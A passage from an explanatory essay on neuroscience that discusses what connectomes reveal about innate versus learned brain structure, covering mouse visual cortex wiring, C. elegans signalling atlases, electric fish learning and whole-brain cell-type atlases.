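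Near misses are extremely common. For an average pair of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the dendrite of one ran within 5 micrometres of the other's axon for only about 9 micrometres. Neurons formed about 1.1 synapses per millimetre of such shared path:

0.009 millimetres × 1.1 synapses per millimetre ≈ 0.01 synapses.

That is roughly one synapse for every hundred pairs. Similar responses raise the odds, but they come nowhere near determining which cells connect.

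The link between similarity and synapse size is also weak. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation. Their p-value for the same test, on 6,608 connected pairs, instead implies a correlation of about 0.12, but even that would account for only 1.3%.

The digital twin also let researchers separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual scene it responds. Axons tended to run alongside the dendrites of cells that matched their own cell in either respect. Once an axon was close, a preference for the same visual features made a synapse more likely, but responding to the same part of the scene generally did not.

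Connected cells in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex preferred edges at similar angles, as earlier studies had found. But unconnected neighbours were just as similar. Ding and colleagues think this is because that patch of cortex favours certain angles. Without the near misses as a control, the result would have suggested that cells tend to connect to others that prefer similar angles.

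They also found that the cells receiving input from one neuron resembled one another more than the pairwise like-to-like rule predicts. This held for three of the four kinds of connection within and between areas.

Errors in the map probably make these effects look smaller than they are. In a typical fully proofread axon, proofreaders could no longer trace the branch at 43% of the branch ends inside the block, so some real partners must have ended up among the controls. A larger uncertainty is that all the wiring comes from one mouse, and the statistics treat its pairs of neurons as independent samples. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later confirmed the rule for 706 connected pairs with a different measure, based on the images that most excite each cell. But it used the same mouse, so it doesn't show how much the rule varies between animals.

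### Byrnes's objection: the map shows trained parameters

Like-to-like wiring could be innate or learned. The MICrONS mouse had been able to see for more than ten weeks. Ding and colleagues note that the larger and more numerous synapses between similar cells fit Hebbian plasticity, in which synapses strengthen when the cells on both sides are active together. They also suggest that chemical guidance during development, the survival of useful branches, or both might explain why axons reach similar cells.

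Byrnes has argued that this ambiguity limits what anyone can learn from a map of the cortex. If the cortex learns its content from scratch, its connections correspond to the weights of a trained network, so a map of them mainly records what the network has learned and gives only indirect information about the learning algorithm. Someone who had the weights of a large language model but not its training code would be in a similar position. Byrnes adds that neuroscientists already have an enormous literature on the structure of the cortex, so one more map would probably tell them little about how it learns.

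The objection applies only to the learning subsystem. Byrnes expects maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem to be very useful, because these regions contain hundreds of specific circuits.

### Marblestone's reply: a map narrows the candidates

Patel raised a similar objection with Marblestone, that engineers know how a language model learns because they built it, and nobody worked it out from the weights. Marblestone agreed that the detailed circuits may be too complicated ever to explain, but thought researchers only needed to identify the brain's architecture, learning rule, starting weights and training signals.

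In this approach, researchers start with several candidate learning algorithms and use the connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" to choose between them. For example, they might ask whether the cortex uses something like backpropagation, or whether each synapse learns only from signals available nearby. With a map, they would also be able to answer many basic questions at once, such as whether the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, connects to hearing areas the same way it connects to visual areas. Answering these with separate experiments takes a very long time.

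Marblestone conceded that a connectome alone doesn't reveal the algorithm. The argument depends on having good candidates that predict different wiring.

### What the mouse data can rule out

Like-to-like connectivity is a weak test of learning algorithms, because very different algorithms produce it. Hebbian learning produces it almost by definition. Ding and colleagues also found it in an artificial network of 1,000 units that they trained to recognise handwritten digits using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce errors. After training, strongly connected units responded more alike than before, and units that shared an input resembled one another more than the pairwise rule predicted. Removing like-to-like connections damaged the network's performance more than removing random connections of the same strength.

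The experiment suggests that the pattern helps a network function. It also supports Byrnes, because a researcher who found the pattern in a map could not tell from it whether the cortex learned by a Hebbian rule or by something closer to backpropagation.

Cells that respond to the same part of a scene often become active together, so a simple rule that rewards joint activity might favour connections between them. Ding and colleagues found no general preference for such connections once axons and dendrites were close. A candidate algorithm therefore has to explain why connections at that scale depend on shared features but not on shared position. Ding and colleagues' digit-reading network can't settle this, because its units have no positions on a sheet of cortex.

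Pairs of neurons joined by several synapses offer another test. These synapses share the same sending and receiving cells, so they have experienced much the same activity. They should end up similar in size if a plasticity rule depended only on the two cells' overall activity, but could differ if it also depended on events in one stretch of dendrite.

The findings on inhibition fit Marblestone's argument better. They describe architecture, which an engineer could use without knowing what any particular cell had learned. The like-to-like results suggest that several areas and layers follow similar rules, as one would expect if the whole cortex ran one general algorithm. But all four areas handle vision, so that claim would need much more evidence.

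Byrnes's objection therefore holds for most individual synapses in the mouse map, but Marblestone's reply applies to patterns across thousands of them. So far those patterns have revealed more about architecture than about the learning rule.

### Maps of younger and deprived animals

To separate innate from learned structure, researchers could map the same area in mice of different ages and with different experience. Mice open their eyes at about two weeks. If inhibitory cells already connected to their usual targets before then, visual experience could not be the cause. If like-to-like connections appeared only afterwards, they would be more likely to reflect learning from what the animal saw.

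Comparing animals of different ages would not be enough to identify innate wiring, because some of it develops late. Researchers would also need maps of adults raised in darkness. A pattern present in both normal and dark-reared adults would not depend on sight, even if it was missing at birth. Neither comparison would fully separate the genome's effects from those of neural activity, because neurons are active before the eyes open and that activity also shapes the cortex.

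One of the larger public maps of rodent cortex that Bae and colleagues list comes from a 26-day-old rat. Rats of that age have been able to see for more than a week. The map covers part of the entorhinal cortex, which links the hippocampus to the rest of the cortex. It includes reconstructions of the local axons of 22 excitatory neurons but no recordings of the cells' activity.

Like-to-like wiring would also be difficult to test in very young mice, because their eyes are still closed and Ding and colleagues needed each neuron's responses to hours of video. Researchers could instead record spontaneous activity, or start recording as soon as the eyes opened, but the results would not be directly comparable with the adult data.

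The effects are also small, so each animal would need many well-traced neurons. Bae and colleagues report that an axon takes 100 to 1,000 corrections and that a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 axon extensions a week. At that rate, one person would need between about six months and seven years to correct 148 axons. A study with three animals in each of three groups would take nine times as long, roughly 4 to 64 person-years. That is far less than the 18,500 person-years estimated earlier for a whole mouse brain, but each block would need months of imaging as well.

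## What a wiring diagram leaves out

Maps of young and dark-reared animals might separate innate connections from learned ones, but they would still show only connections. A signal's effect at a synapse also depends on molecules and electrical properties that electron microscopes capture poorly or not at all. The worm *C. elegans* is the best animal for finding out how much this matters. Its wiring map dates from 1986, each of its 302 neurons has a name, and researchers can now stimulate them one at a time and watch how the others respond.

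### Checking the worm's map against its signals

For decades nobody could compare the worm's wiring diagram with activity across its brain, because its neurons look alike in recordings. In 2021 researchers introduced a strain whose neurons can be told apart by colour. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the first comparison found no correlation between wiring and activity, and an independent team got the same result a year later. But those recordings captured only neurons that happened to be active, and two cells can be active together because a third drives both.

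Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated the neurons directly. They gave worms two extra proteins in every neuron, one that activates the cell when light hits it and one that glows when the cell is active. A laser spot about the size of a neuron activated one cell every 30 seconds, for up to 40 minutes per worm, while a microscope recorded the other neurons. Data from 113 worms cover 23,433 ordered pairs among the 188 neurons in the head, or two-thirds of the possible pairs.

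Stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other in 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%. Randi and colleagues call such a pair functionally connected, whether the signal travels directly or through other cells. The true number is probably higher, because many pairs passed neither the strict test for a connection nor the test for its absence. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, since a neuron's activity can only fall if it was already active.

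The wiring helped predict these results. Neurons joined by a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart, but a large fraction of the directly wired pairs counted as functionally unconnected.

Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network to account for indirect routes, using connection strengths from the map and signs inferred from gene expression. They scored the match with R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than giving every pair the average response. The simulation scored below 0. They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but remained poor.

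Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment. The worms could barely move during recording, and their added genes had made them sluggish. After the drug treatment that switches on the light-sensitive protein, worms of this strain crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The simulation also relied on assumed response times. But many directly wired pairs of neurons showed no response, a result that doesn't depend on any simulation and has to be explained by looking at what the map omits.

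### Synaptic strength

When a pulse reaches a synapse, the sending cell releases packets of transmitter, and receptors on the receiving cell respond. A larger synapse has room for more packets and more receptors, so its size in an electron microscope image should indicate its strength.

In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler, Köstinger and colleagues measured the strength of connections between pairs of pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex, then found the same synapses under an electron microscope. Strength rose in proportion to synapse size. The method is laborious, the sample was small, and the same ratio of strength to size may not hold for inhibitory synapses or other cell types.

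A synapse's size also partly reflects its history. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (2015), Bartol, Bromer and colleagues examined pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite in a rat's hippocampus. The two synapses in each pair were nearly the same size, as expected if their shared activity had determined it. From the small differences, the team estimated that synapses there come in at least 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits each.

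Synapse size is therefore a useful but incomplete proxy. Models of the worm and the fly usually use a cruder one, the number of synapses between two cells, which counts every synapse equally. Some synapses in the wiring may also send no signal. According to The Transmitter's article, mice appear to have many of these silent synapses.

### Receptors and sign

Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on the receptor as well as the transmitter. In the worm, the neuron SAADL releases acetylcholine, which excites many cells. But SAADL's target OLLR has a receptor that lets in chloride when acetylcholine binds to it, making OLLR less likely to fire. When Randi and colleagues stimulated SAADL, OLLR's activity fell.

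Software can often predict the transmitter from microscope images, as in the fly maps, but not the receptors. Gene expression can fill part of this gap, as it did for OLLR, but it doesn't always give the right answer. For example, the worm's AFD neuron has the molecules needed to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a short protein-like signaling molecule.

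Similarly, some neurons in the mammalian midbrain release two or more of dopamine, glutamate and the inhibitory transmitter GABA. Someone with only the map, or only a list of expressed genes, would have to guess such a cell's net effect, so experimenters need to measure it.

### Electrical synapses

At a gap junction, channels connect the insides of two cells, and current flows through them without a transmitter. Most gap junctions carry current both ways, so they tend to make the cells' activity more alike. In the worm, the left and right neurons of a pair often share gap junctions. Randi and colleagues found that these left-right pairs were eight times as likely to be functionally connected as random pairs, though they also have similar wiring and gene expression.

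Gap junctions are hard to see because the two membranes come within about 2 to 4 nanometres of each other. A typical voxel is 4 nanometres wide and 40 nanometres deep, so the gap can disappear inside a single voxel. A careful observer can sometimes recognise a junction in a good image, and people have annotated many in the worm *C. elegans*. *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) analyses updated maps of both chemical synapses and gap junctions for both sexes of the worm. The whole-brain fly maps include only chemical synapses.

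Even in the worm, gap junctions are uncertain. Of four connectomes, three show no wired connection between the left and right AVD neurons, and the fourth shows only a very weak gap junction. Labeling junction proteins with antibodies, as has already been done in support cells with the LICONN method, would be more reliable, but it would still not show how much current a junction carries.

### Signals that travel without wires

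Neurons also release chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with a matching receptor. These include neuropeptides and monoamines such as dopamine and serotonin. Many are neuromodulators, which change how strongly neurons respond to other inputs. In the small network of neurons that controls the crab's stomach, neuromodulators determine which of several possible circuits is active, although the wiring stays the same.

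Electron microscope images show dense-core vesicles, the dark-centred packets that hold many of these chemicals, but not which peptide a vesicle contains or which cells can detect it.

The worm's RID neuron shows that a wiring diagram can miss signals carried by peptides. RID makes only a few weak synapses, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have almost no effect on the sensory neurons URX, ADL and AWB. In living worms, all three responded strongly. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four connectomes. All three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID releases. When Randi and colleagues repeated the test in 18 mutant worms that can't properly release dense-core vesicles, which carry peptides, the responses shrank or vanished.

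They then searched the whole atlas for pairs that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and found 53, about 4% of the functional connections. This is a minimum, because the search misses pairs that communicate both through synapses and without them. Signals in these pairs were about as fast as those in other functional connections, with some taking less than a second. The wiring matched the mutants' responses better than those of ordinary worms, but still poorly, so wireless signals explain only part of the original mismatch.

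Other researchers have mapped possible peptide signals by combining gene expression with tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. In this 2023 neuropeptide connectome, neurons have more peptide links than synaptic ones on average, according to The Transmitter. AVD is among the map's 25 most connected cell types, and AVD neurons also appear often among the 53 pairs. But a matching peptide and receptor show only that two cells could communicate. Peptide signaling also depends on distance, and Randi and colleagues caution that signals of this kind may be slower, weaker or more local in a mammal's much larger brain.

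### Excitability

Two neurons with identical inputs can respond differently, because each has its own mix of ion channels, the pores that control its voltage. The mix determines how much input a cell needs before it responds and whether it keeps responding or soon stops. Zanichelli and colleagues list ion channels among the features that electron microscopy barely captures. Gene expression shows which channels a cell makes but not how many reach each part of its membrane.

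Modellers therefore guess or tune these values, which can unfairly favour the real wiring, as in the fly models. Shiu's model used the same threshold for every fly neuron and still predicted many feeding responses, so a circuit built from strong, direct pathways may not need the exact values. The compass probably needs them more, because it has to balance excitation and inhibition closely enough to hold a heading in the dark.

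### How many recordings a mapped network needs

Recording a neuron reveals much of what its ion channels and receptors do together, but nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) worked out how much a few recordings help when the wiring is known but the properties of the individual neurons are not.

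One method uses two simulated networks. The "teacher" stands in for a real brain, and everything about it is known. The "student" has the same connections but has to learn the properties of the individual neurons. A 2024 talk for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar reported that a student trained only to do the teacher's task often did it with different internal activity. When the student was also trained to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match too. The theory can also be used to identify the most informative neurons to record.

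This is partly because a complete map greatly reduces the number of unknowns. A network of 300 neurons has 90,000 possible connections. Once those are mapped, if each neuron has two hidden properties, say a threshold and a gain (how steeply its response rises with its input), only 600 unknowns remain. Connected neurons also influence one another, so a recording of one cell carries information about many others.

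Lappalainen and colleagues found that in some versions of flyvis, a model of the fly's visual system, a cell that detects upward motion in the fly responded to downward motion. A recording from one such cell in a real fly would have been enough to reject those versions.

The theory gives the student exact synaptic strengths, and no chemical in its teacher bypasses the wiring, so real brains are a harder case. Even so, a later worm study points the same way. Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton trained a model on part of the atlas data and tested whether it could infer the rest. They allowed signals to travel only along connections in the worm's map. The model captured many responses, including some between neurons that share no synapse, apparently through indirect routes. Models with scrambled wiring, or with no wiring constraint, did poorly.

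This result seems to contradict the poor fit of 2023 because the two studies used the map differently. The earlier simulation took most of its properties from anatomy and standard assumptions, whereas Creamer's model learned them from stimulation experiments. Leifer now thinks most signalling in the worm follows the wires. The map appears to work well as a constraint on a model that has other data, but not as a model by itself.

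The two networks also differ in their large-scale organisation. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared groups of densely connected neurons in the wiring with those in the signalling atlas. According to The Transmitter, the groups matched only in the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. The most connected neurons also differed, except for a pair called AVE that helps the worm crawl backwards. Researchers often look for design principles by studying the most connected cells in a connectome, but these may therefore be the wrong cells to study.

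More limited worm models can reproduce particular behaviours. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* simulates the core neurons that switch the worm between crawling forwards and backwards. Without any input, the forward neurons settled at higher activity than the reversal neurons, which biases the network towards forward movement. But four decades after the worm's map appeared, no model yet reproduces the signals of the whole worm.

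### Adding the missing data

One remedy is to add molecular labels to the map itself. PRISM and LICONN already do this for some synaptic proteins. Labels for receptors and ion channels would help researchers infer whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory and how readily a neuron fires. But each label covers only one molecule, and researchers don't know how many labels they need.

Another approach is to record activity before mapping the same animal. The Fish Fire&Wire data that Januszewski and Jain describe come from a larval zebrafish, which is transparent, so a microscope can record activity in nearly all its neurons while it is alive. Because the recording and the map come from the same fish, modellers don't have to assume that two different fish had the same connections. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired datasets exceptionally rare, and expect recordings to lag further behind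 maps as the brains get larger.

Watching neural activity may not be enough to show which neurons affect each other, for the same reason that the early worm comparisons were hard to interpret. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, propose stimulating neurons at random times instead. If neurons A and B often fire together, a third neuron might be driving both. But that neuron can't control when an experimenter shines a light on A, so if B reliably responds to the light, A must affect B, directly or through other cells.

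The connectome makes it feasible to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the others. The male fly has about 28 billion ordered pairs of neurons and 25.6 million connections, so the map rules out a direct synaptic effect for more than 99.9% of pairs. Pospisil and colleagues use the connectome as a starting assumption and estimate the strengths of the remaining connections from experiments. The resulting model, an "effectome", would describe one state of the brain, and learning or a neuromodulator could change the effects it describes.

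### A learning rule joined to a map

A plasticity rule describes how connections change, so no map or single recording can reveal it. The best case so far of a map helping to explain learning comes from the elephantnose fish, an African species that finds prey partly by sensing the weak electric fields other animals give off. The fish also emits much stronger pulses of its own, and its low-frequency electric receptors respond to each one for about a tenth of a second. If the brain blocked the signal for that long, the fish would miss prey, so the brain learns to predict the response and cancel it.

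Curtis Bell demonstrated this in experiments that *A History of Corollary Discharge* describes. Bell used a drug to silence a fish's electric organ while its brain kept issuing the command to emit a pulse, and he delivered an artificial pulse with each command. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe, the part of the hindbrain that receives the signals, responded strongly at first and then less and less. When Bell removed the artificial pulse, the command alone produced roughly the opposite of the original response, a learned negative image of the expected input.

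An anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens a synapse when both cells are active together, can produce such an image. For one input fibre, the rule is

Δ*w* = −*η* *x* *y*, where *y* = *s* + *w* *x*.

Here *x* is the activity that the command produces in the fibre, *w* is the strength of its synapse, *s* is the response to the pulse, *y* is the cell's total response and *η* is the learning speed. With *x* fixed at 1, every pulse reduces *y* by a fraction *η*, until *w* equals −*s* and the two cancel. The cell still responds to anything that differs from the prediction, such as a nearby worm.

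A larger *η* reduces the response faster but makes the synapse's prediction more sensitive to noise in *s*. At 0.3, only 3% of the response remains after 10 pulses. At 0.03, 74% remains, and it takes about 100 pulses to bring that down to 5%. But if *s* also varies randomly from pulse to pulse, the prediction fluctuates by about 42% of the size of the noise when *η* is 0.3, compared with 12% when it is 0.03.

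The fish has both kinds of cell, and physiologists didn't know why. In a September 2026 *Nature* study, Krista Perks, Salomon Muller and colleagues used electron microscopy to map how these cells connect. They found that the lobe always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones, according to *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute. Muller thinks the fast cells adapt quickly and the slow ones provide stability.

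Some of the same researchers had already studied how this circuit learns across several layers, where a cell in the middle has to change its own synapses and also pass useful signals on. Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, found that doing both requires the middle cells to handle learning and signalling in separate compartments.

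Januszewski and Jain call the new work the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The work supports Marblestone's view that a map can help explain a learning algorithm when researchers already have a good candidate for it. Decades of recordings had supplied the rule and the two speeds, and the map showed how the circuit combines them. The fish's task also makes the rule easier to identify than it would be in the cortex, because the cell's own unwanted response is the error to reduce.

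The finding could be useful in AI, where networks often lose old skills when they learn new ones. An engineer could pair fast and slow weights without copying any of the fish's wiring.

### Which priors each omission hides

| Missing from the map | What it hides | Where to look instead |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | How much each innate connection matters | Synapse size, stimulation |
| Receptors and sign | Whether an innate pathway triggers an action or suppresses it | Gene expression, antibody labels |
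| Gap junctions | Fast innate links between cells | Labels for junction proteins |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Reward signals and states such as hunger | Gene expression, mutants, stimulation |
| Excitability | The innate settings that make a circuit work | Recordings from a subset of neurons |
| Plasticity rules | How the brain learns | Experiments that change synapses |

In Byrnes's division of the brain, the hypothalamus contains many of the innate drives. It relies heavily on neuropeptides such as oxytocin, whose signaling a wiring diagram leaves out, so a map of its synapses alone could miss much of how those drives work.

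The lack of plasticity rules in a connectome matters most to an engineer who wants to copy the ability to learn. Training can supply unknown connection strengths, signs and thresholds, as it did for a model of the fly's visual system. But that model was trained by gradient descent, an engineer's rule rather than the fly's own. If the cortex starts with little useful content, as Byrnes argues, then evolution mostly supplied its architecture and plasticity rules, and a connectome directly shows only the architecture.

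## What cell atlases say about where innate structure sits

A wiring diagram leaves out a neuron's receptors, ion channels and neuropeptides, which depend on the genes the cell expresses. A cell atlas catalogues the cell types in a brain, sorted mainly by gene expression, and shows where each type is. The first detailed atlases of whole mammalian brains appeared in late 2023. They show that the cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but relatively few types, while most types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Some neuroscientists conclude that these deep regions hold the most detailed evolved instructions.

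### How to make a cell atlas

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, so its RNA shows which genes are active. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues used this to sort the cells of the mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023). They dissected the brains of 317 mice, separated the cells with an enzyme, and attached a chemical barcode to each cell's RNA. Sequencing the RNA gave a list of active genes for about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of the number in one mouse brain. They kept about 4 million after discarding damaged cells and debris.

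Software then grouped cells with similar gene expression into clusters and kept splitting them as long as the resulting clusters were clearly different. Usually, at least eight genes had to separate any two clusters. For most of the data, a gene counted only if at least half the cells in one cluster expressed it and it was much rarer in the other. For example, if 60% of the cells in the first cluster expressed the gene, fewer than 18% of those in the second could express it. This produced 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal. Yao and colleagues treat each cluster as a provisional cell type and group the clusters into 338 broader subclasses.

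Separating the cells destroys the record of where they were, so the team took 59 thin slices through another mouse's brain and applied fluorescent probes that stick to the RNA of 500 chosen genes. They counted the probes in each cell under a microscope and used software to match the cell to the most similar cluster. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, did the same with more than 1,100 genes and about 10 million cells, and found over 99% of the clusters in the tissue.

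*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) describes another atlas, built by sequencing the RNA of 4.4 million cell nuclei, which survive processing better than whole cells. The team found 4,998 clusters.

The human data are sparser. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes a survey of more than 3 million nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. The researchers sorted them into 461 clusters and then 3,313 subclusters, which include support cells as well as neurons. The survey was one of 21 papers published together in October 2023. According to The Transmitter's *Vast diversity of human brain cell types revealed*, others in the set compared humans with four other primate species. Comparisons between mammals have mostly found that cell types differ in proportion, location and detailed gene expression,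 and have rarely found a type that one species has and another lacks.

### Most types are in the deep regions

The table shows how the mouse clusters divide among the main groups of neurons in Yao and colleagues' atlas.

| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory, from the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory, from the same areas, the striatum and nearby structures | 52 | 1,051 |
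| All kinds, from the hypothalamus and part of the amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, from the thalamus and a small neighbouring structure | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin, from the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory, from the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The second and third rows overlap slightly. The three groups centred on the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain about 74% of all neuronal clusters. The excitatory neurons of the cortex and related regions, which do most of the cortex's long-distance signalling, account for only 10% of clusters.

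Uneven sampling can't explain this, because the researchers sequenced far more cells from the cortex and related regions than from the deep regions. Sequencing more cells should have revealed more rare types, yet the cortical regions had an intermediate number of types. Hongkui Zeng, who led the work, told The Scientist, in *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain*, that the team had "assumed that other parts of the brain would be similar to the cortex."

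The human survey shows the same pattern. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that the brainstem and hypothalamus have many more types of neuron than the cortex. One loose group of neurons, common in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, accounts for 1,145 of the 3,313 human subclusters but only about 9% of the cells.

The cortex, by contrast, reuses its cell types across areas. The Allen Institute also describes a study that found the same 24 subclasses in all eight areas of human cortex it examined. The areas differed mainly in how many cells of each excitatory subclass they had, and the primary visual cortex was the most distinctive.

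### Chen and Macosko's scaling argument

Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who also worked on the atlas made from nuclei, offer an explanation in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. For each major region of the mouse brain, they plot the number of neurons against the number of cell types. They describe the relationship as a power law:

*T* = *c* *N*^α

*T* is the number of types, *N* is the number of neurons and *c* is a constant. The exponent α determines how fast *T* grows with *N*. If α is 0.2, a region with ten times as many neurons has about 1.6 times as many types. If α is 1.2, it has about 16 times as many.

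Chen and Macosko argue that the two subsystems in Byrnes's theory follow different laws, with α well below 1 in the learning subsystem (cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus) and above 1 in the steering subsystem. They place the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum (a deep structure that receives much of the striatum's output) in the steering subsystem. They give no value for either exponent in the text.

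In their account, the learning subsystem gains capacity by repeating a few modules, much as engineers make a language model more capable by adding weights without rewriting its code. The human cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, mainly because the cells that produce neurons divided more. Small differences between cortical areas would then be like different settings of one learning algorithm.

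Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the "business logic" in commercial software, the code that handles tax rules and other arbitrary requirements one by one. They argue that each task the subsystem handles needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, and therefore its own cells. To control swallowing, for example, a circuit in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. An animal can't safely learn this by trial and error, so the genome has to specify it.

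This would also help explain how the genome uses its limited space. Suppose the genome stored the probability of a connection between every pair of types, at one byte per pair. The table for the 3,875 clusters in the three deep groups would take up 15 megabytes. The table for the 517 excitatory clusters of the cortex and its relatives would take up 0.27 megabytes, about 1/56 as much. Both would fit easily in the mouse genome. If wiring rules work roughly like this, most of the information about which types connect concerns the deep regions, as Marblestone expected.

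The paper is more an application of Byrnes's theory than an independent test of it. Byrnes helped the authors develop it, and they also discussed it with Marblestone. But the counts come from atlases made for other purposes.

### How much the counts depend on method

Nobody knows how many cell types a brain has, and the number in an atlas depends on how finely its makers divide the cells. Earlier surveys of the mouse brain, with 500,000 to 700,000 cells, found several hundred types. *A global view of aging and Alzheimer’s pathogenesis-associated cell population dynamics* used a different clustering method and found 359 subclusters in the mouse brain. The count for one part of the human temporal lobe rose from 75 types in 2019 to 125 in a later study with far more cells.

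The two large mouse atlases have similar total cluster counts but differ on particular groups of cells. Yao and colleagues count 67 clusters of dopamine neurons, while Langlieb and colleagues count 13. For neurons that release acetylcholine, the counts are 48 and 102. Part of the difference comes from the teams' rules for deciding which transmitter a cell releases. Dopamine neurons carry some of the brain's best-known teaching signals, so an engineer who treated each type as a separate signal would get very different totals from the two atlases.

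The threshold matters more in the deep regions, where a stricter rule would merge more clusters because they are more alike. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain are numerous but closely related, while those in the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum are fewer and more distinct. The team also relaxed its rule for a few mixed groups of hindbrain neurons, but reclustering these and some support cells added fewer than 100 clusters to the atlas.

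The overall pattern still holds under a much coarser classification. The three deep groups contain 74% of the neuronal subclasses and 74% of the clusters, even though there are 16 times as many clusters as subclasses. Subclasses are also more reliable. When Yao and colleagues tested whether software could assign cells back to their original groups, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters.

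A threshold also draws sharp boundaries where change is gradual. In the human survey, gene expression in the excitatory neurons of the upper cortical layers changes gradually from one area to the next. Zhang and colleagues also found gradual changes across the mouse brain. Where cells vary continuously, the number of clusters depends heavily on the method, and a low count can hide real differences between cells.

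Measured diversity also depends on the size of the area examined. Single areas of mouse cortex contain more clusters than many of the nuclei (small cell groups) in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Cortical types are spread widely and mixed together, while deep types tend to be confined to one place. Yet when Zhang and colleagues counted the subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours, they found more variety in the deep regions. Both results can be true because a cortical area includes all the cortical layers, while a neuron's 50 nearest neighbours may lie in just one or two.

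The power laws are less secure than the basic pattern. The plot compares regions within one species, so it can't show what happens when evolution enlarges a region. Only six regions count as learning centres, which leaves few points for estimating a slope. The thalamus, which passes sensory signals to the cortex, is in neither list of subsystems, although it has few cell types for its size.

### Repetition does not prove learning

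Chen and Macosko infer that a region with many copies of a few cell types is built for learning. The fly's optic lobes are a counterexample. They have many neurons and few types because they repeat one circuit, but much of their wiring is innate, and the fly wires the circuit's motion detectors before it first uses its adult eyes.

An evolutionary psychologist could therefore accept the atlas data and still argue that the cortex has useful innate wiring. Gene expression shows that cortical areas are built from similar parts, but not how those parts connect.

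Gene expression may also miss some differences between cell types. The male fly's map lists more than twice as many types as the mouse atlas, although a mouse brain has about 400 times as many neurons. Researchers defined many of the fly types by shape and connections, so some clusters in the mouse atlas may contain several types with different wiring. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities*, point out that existing atlases of cell type density don't combine gene expression with shape and electrical behaviour. They attempt to do so in their own atlas of the mouse brain.

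Genes for transcription factors, which control other genes, identify a cell's type particularly well. Using just 534 of them, software assigned cells to the right subclass 94% of the time, compared with 98% using all 8,460 informative genes and 88% using 857 genes for adhesion molecules, which help cells attach to each other. Adult cells thus retain some of the code that helped to form them, but the atlas can't show which partners that code led them to connect with during development.

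### Deep types may serve the body more than learning

The diversity of cell types in the deep regions could reflect a rich set of reward signals or the demands of keeping an animal alive. Chen and Macosko's main example, swallowing, needs elaborate innate wiring but no reward function. The same is true of many circuits for breathing, heart rate and digestion. Yao and colleagues interpret the deep cell types more broadly, as serving survival functions such as feeding, reproduction and energy balance.

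The strongest evidence for reward comes from experiments on particular cells. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of neurons in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea or the effects of social isolation. Surgeons have produced despair, shame and unusual generosity in a few patients by stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. These cases show that some deep cells can control motivation, but not what share of the thousands of types do so.

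Sex differences are another clue to innate behaviour. Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters made up mostly or entirely of cells from one sex, most of them in the hypothalamus, hindbrain, pallidum and part of the amygdala. Like the male-only neurons in flies, these clusters are good places to look for circuits behind courtship, aggression or parenting, although gene expression alone can't show which of these behaviours, if any, a cell controls.

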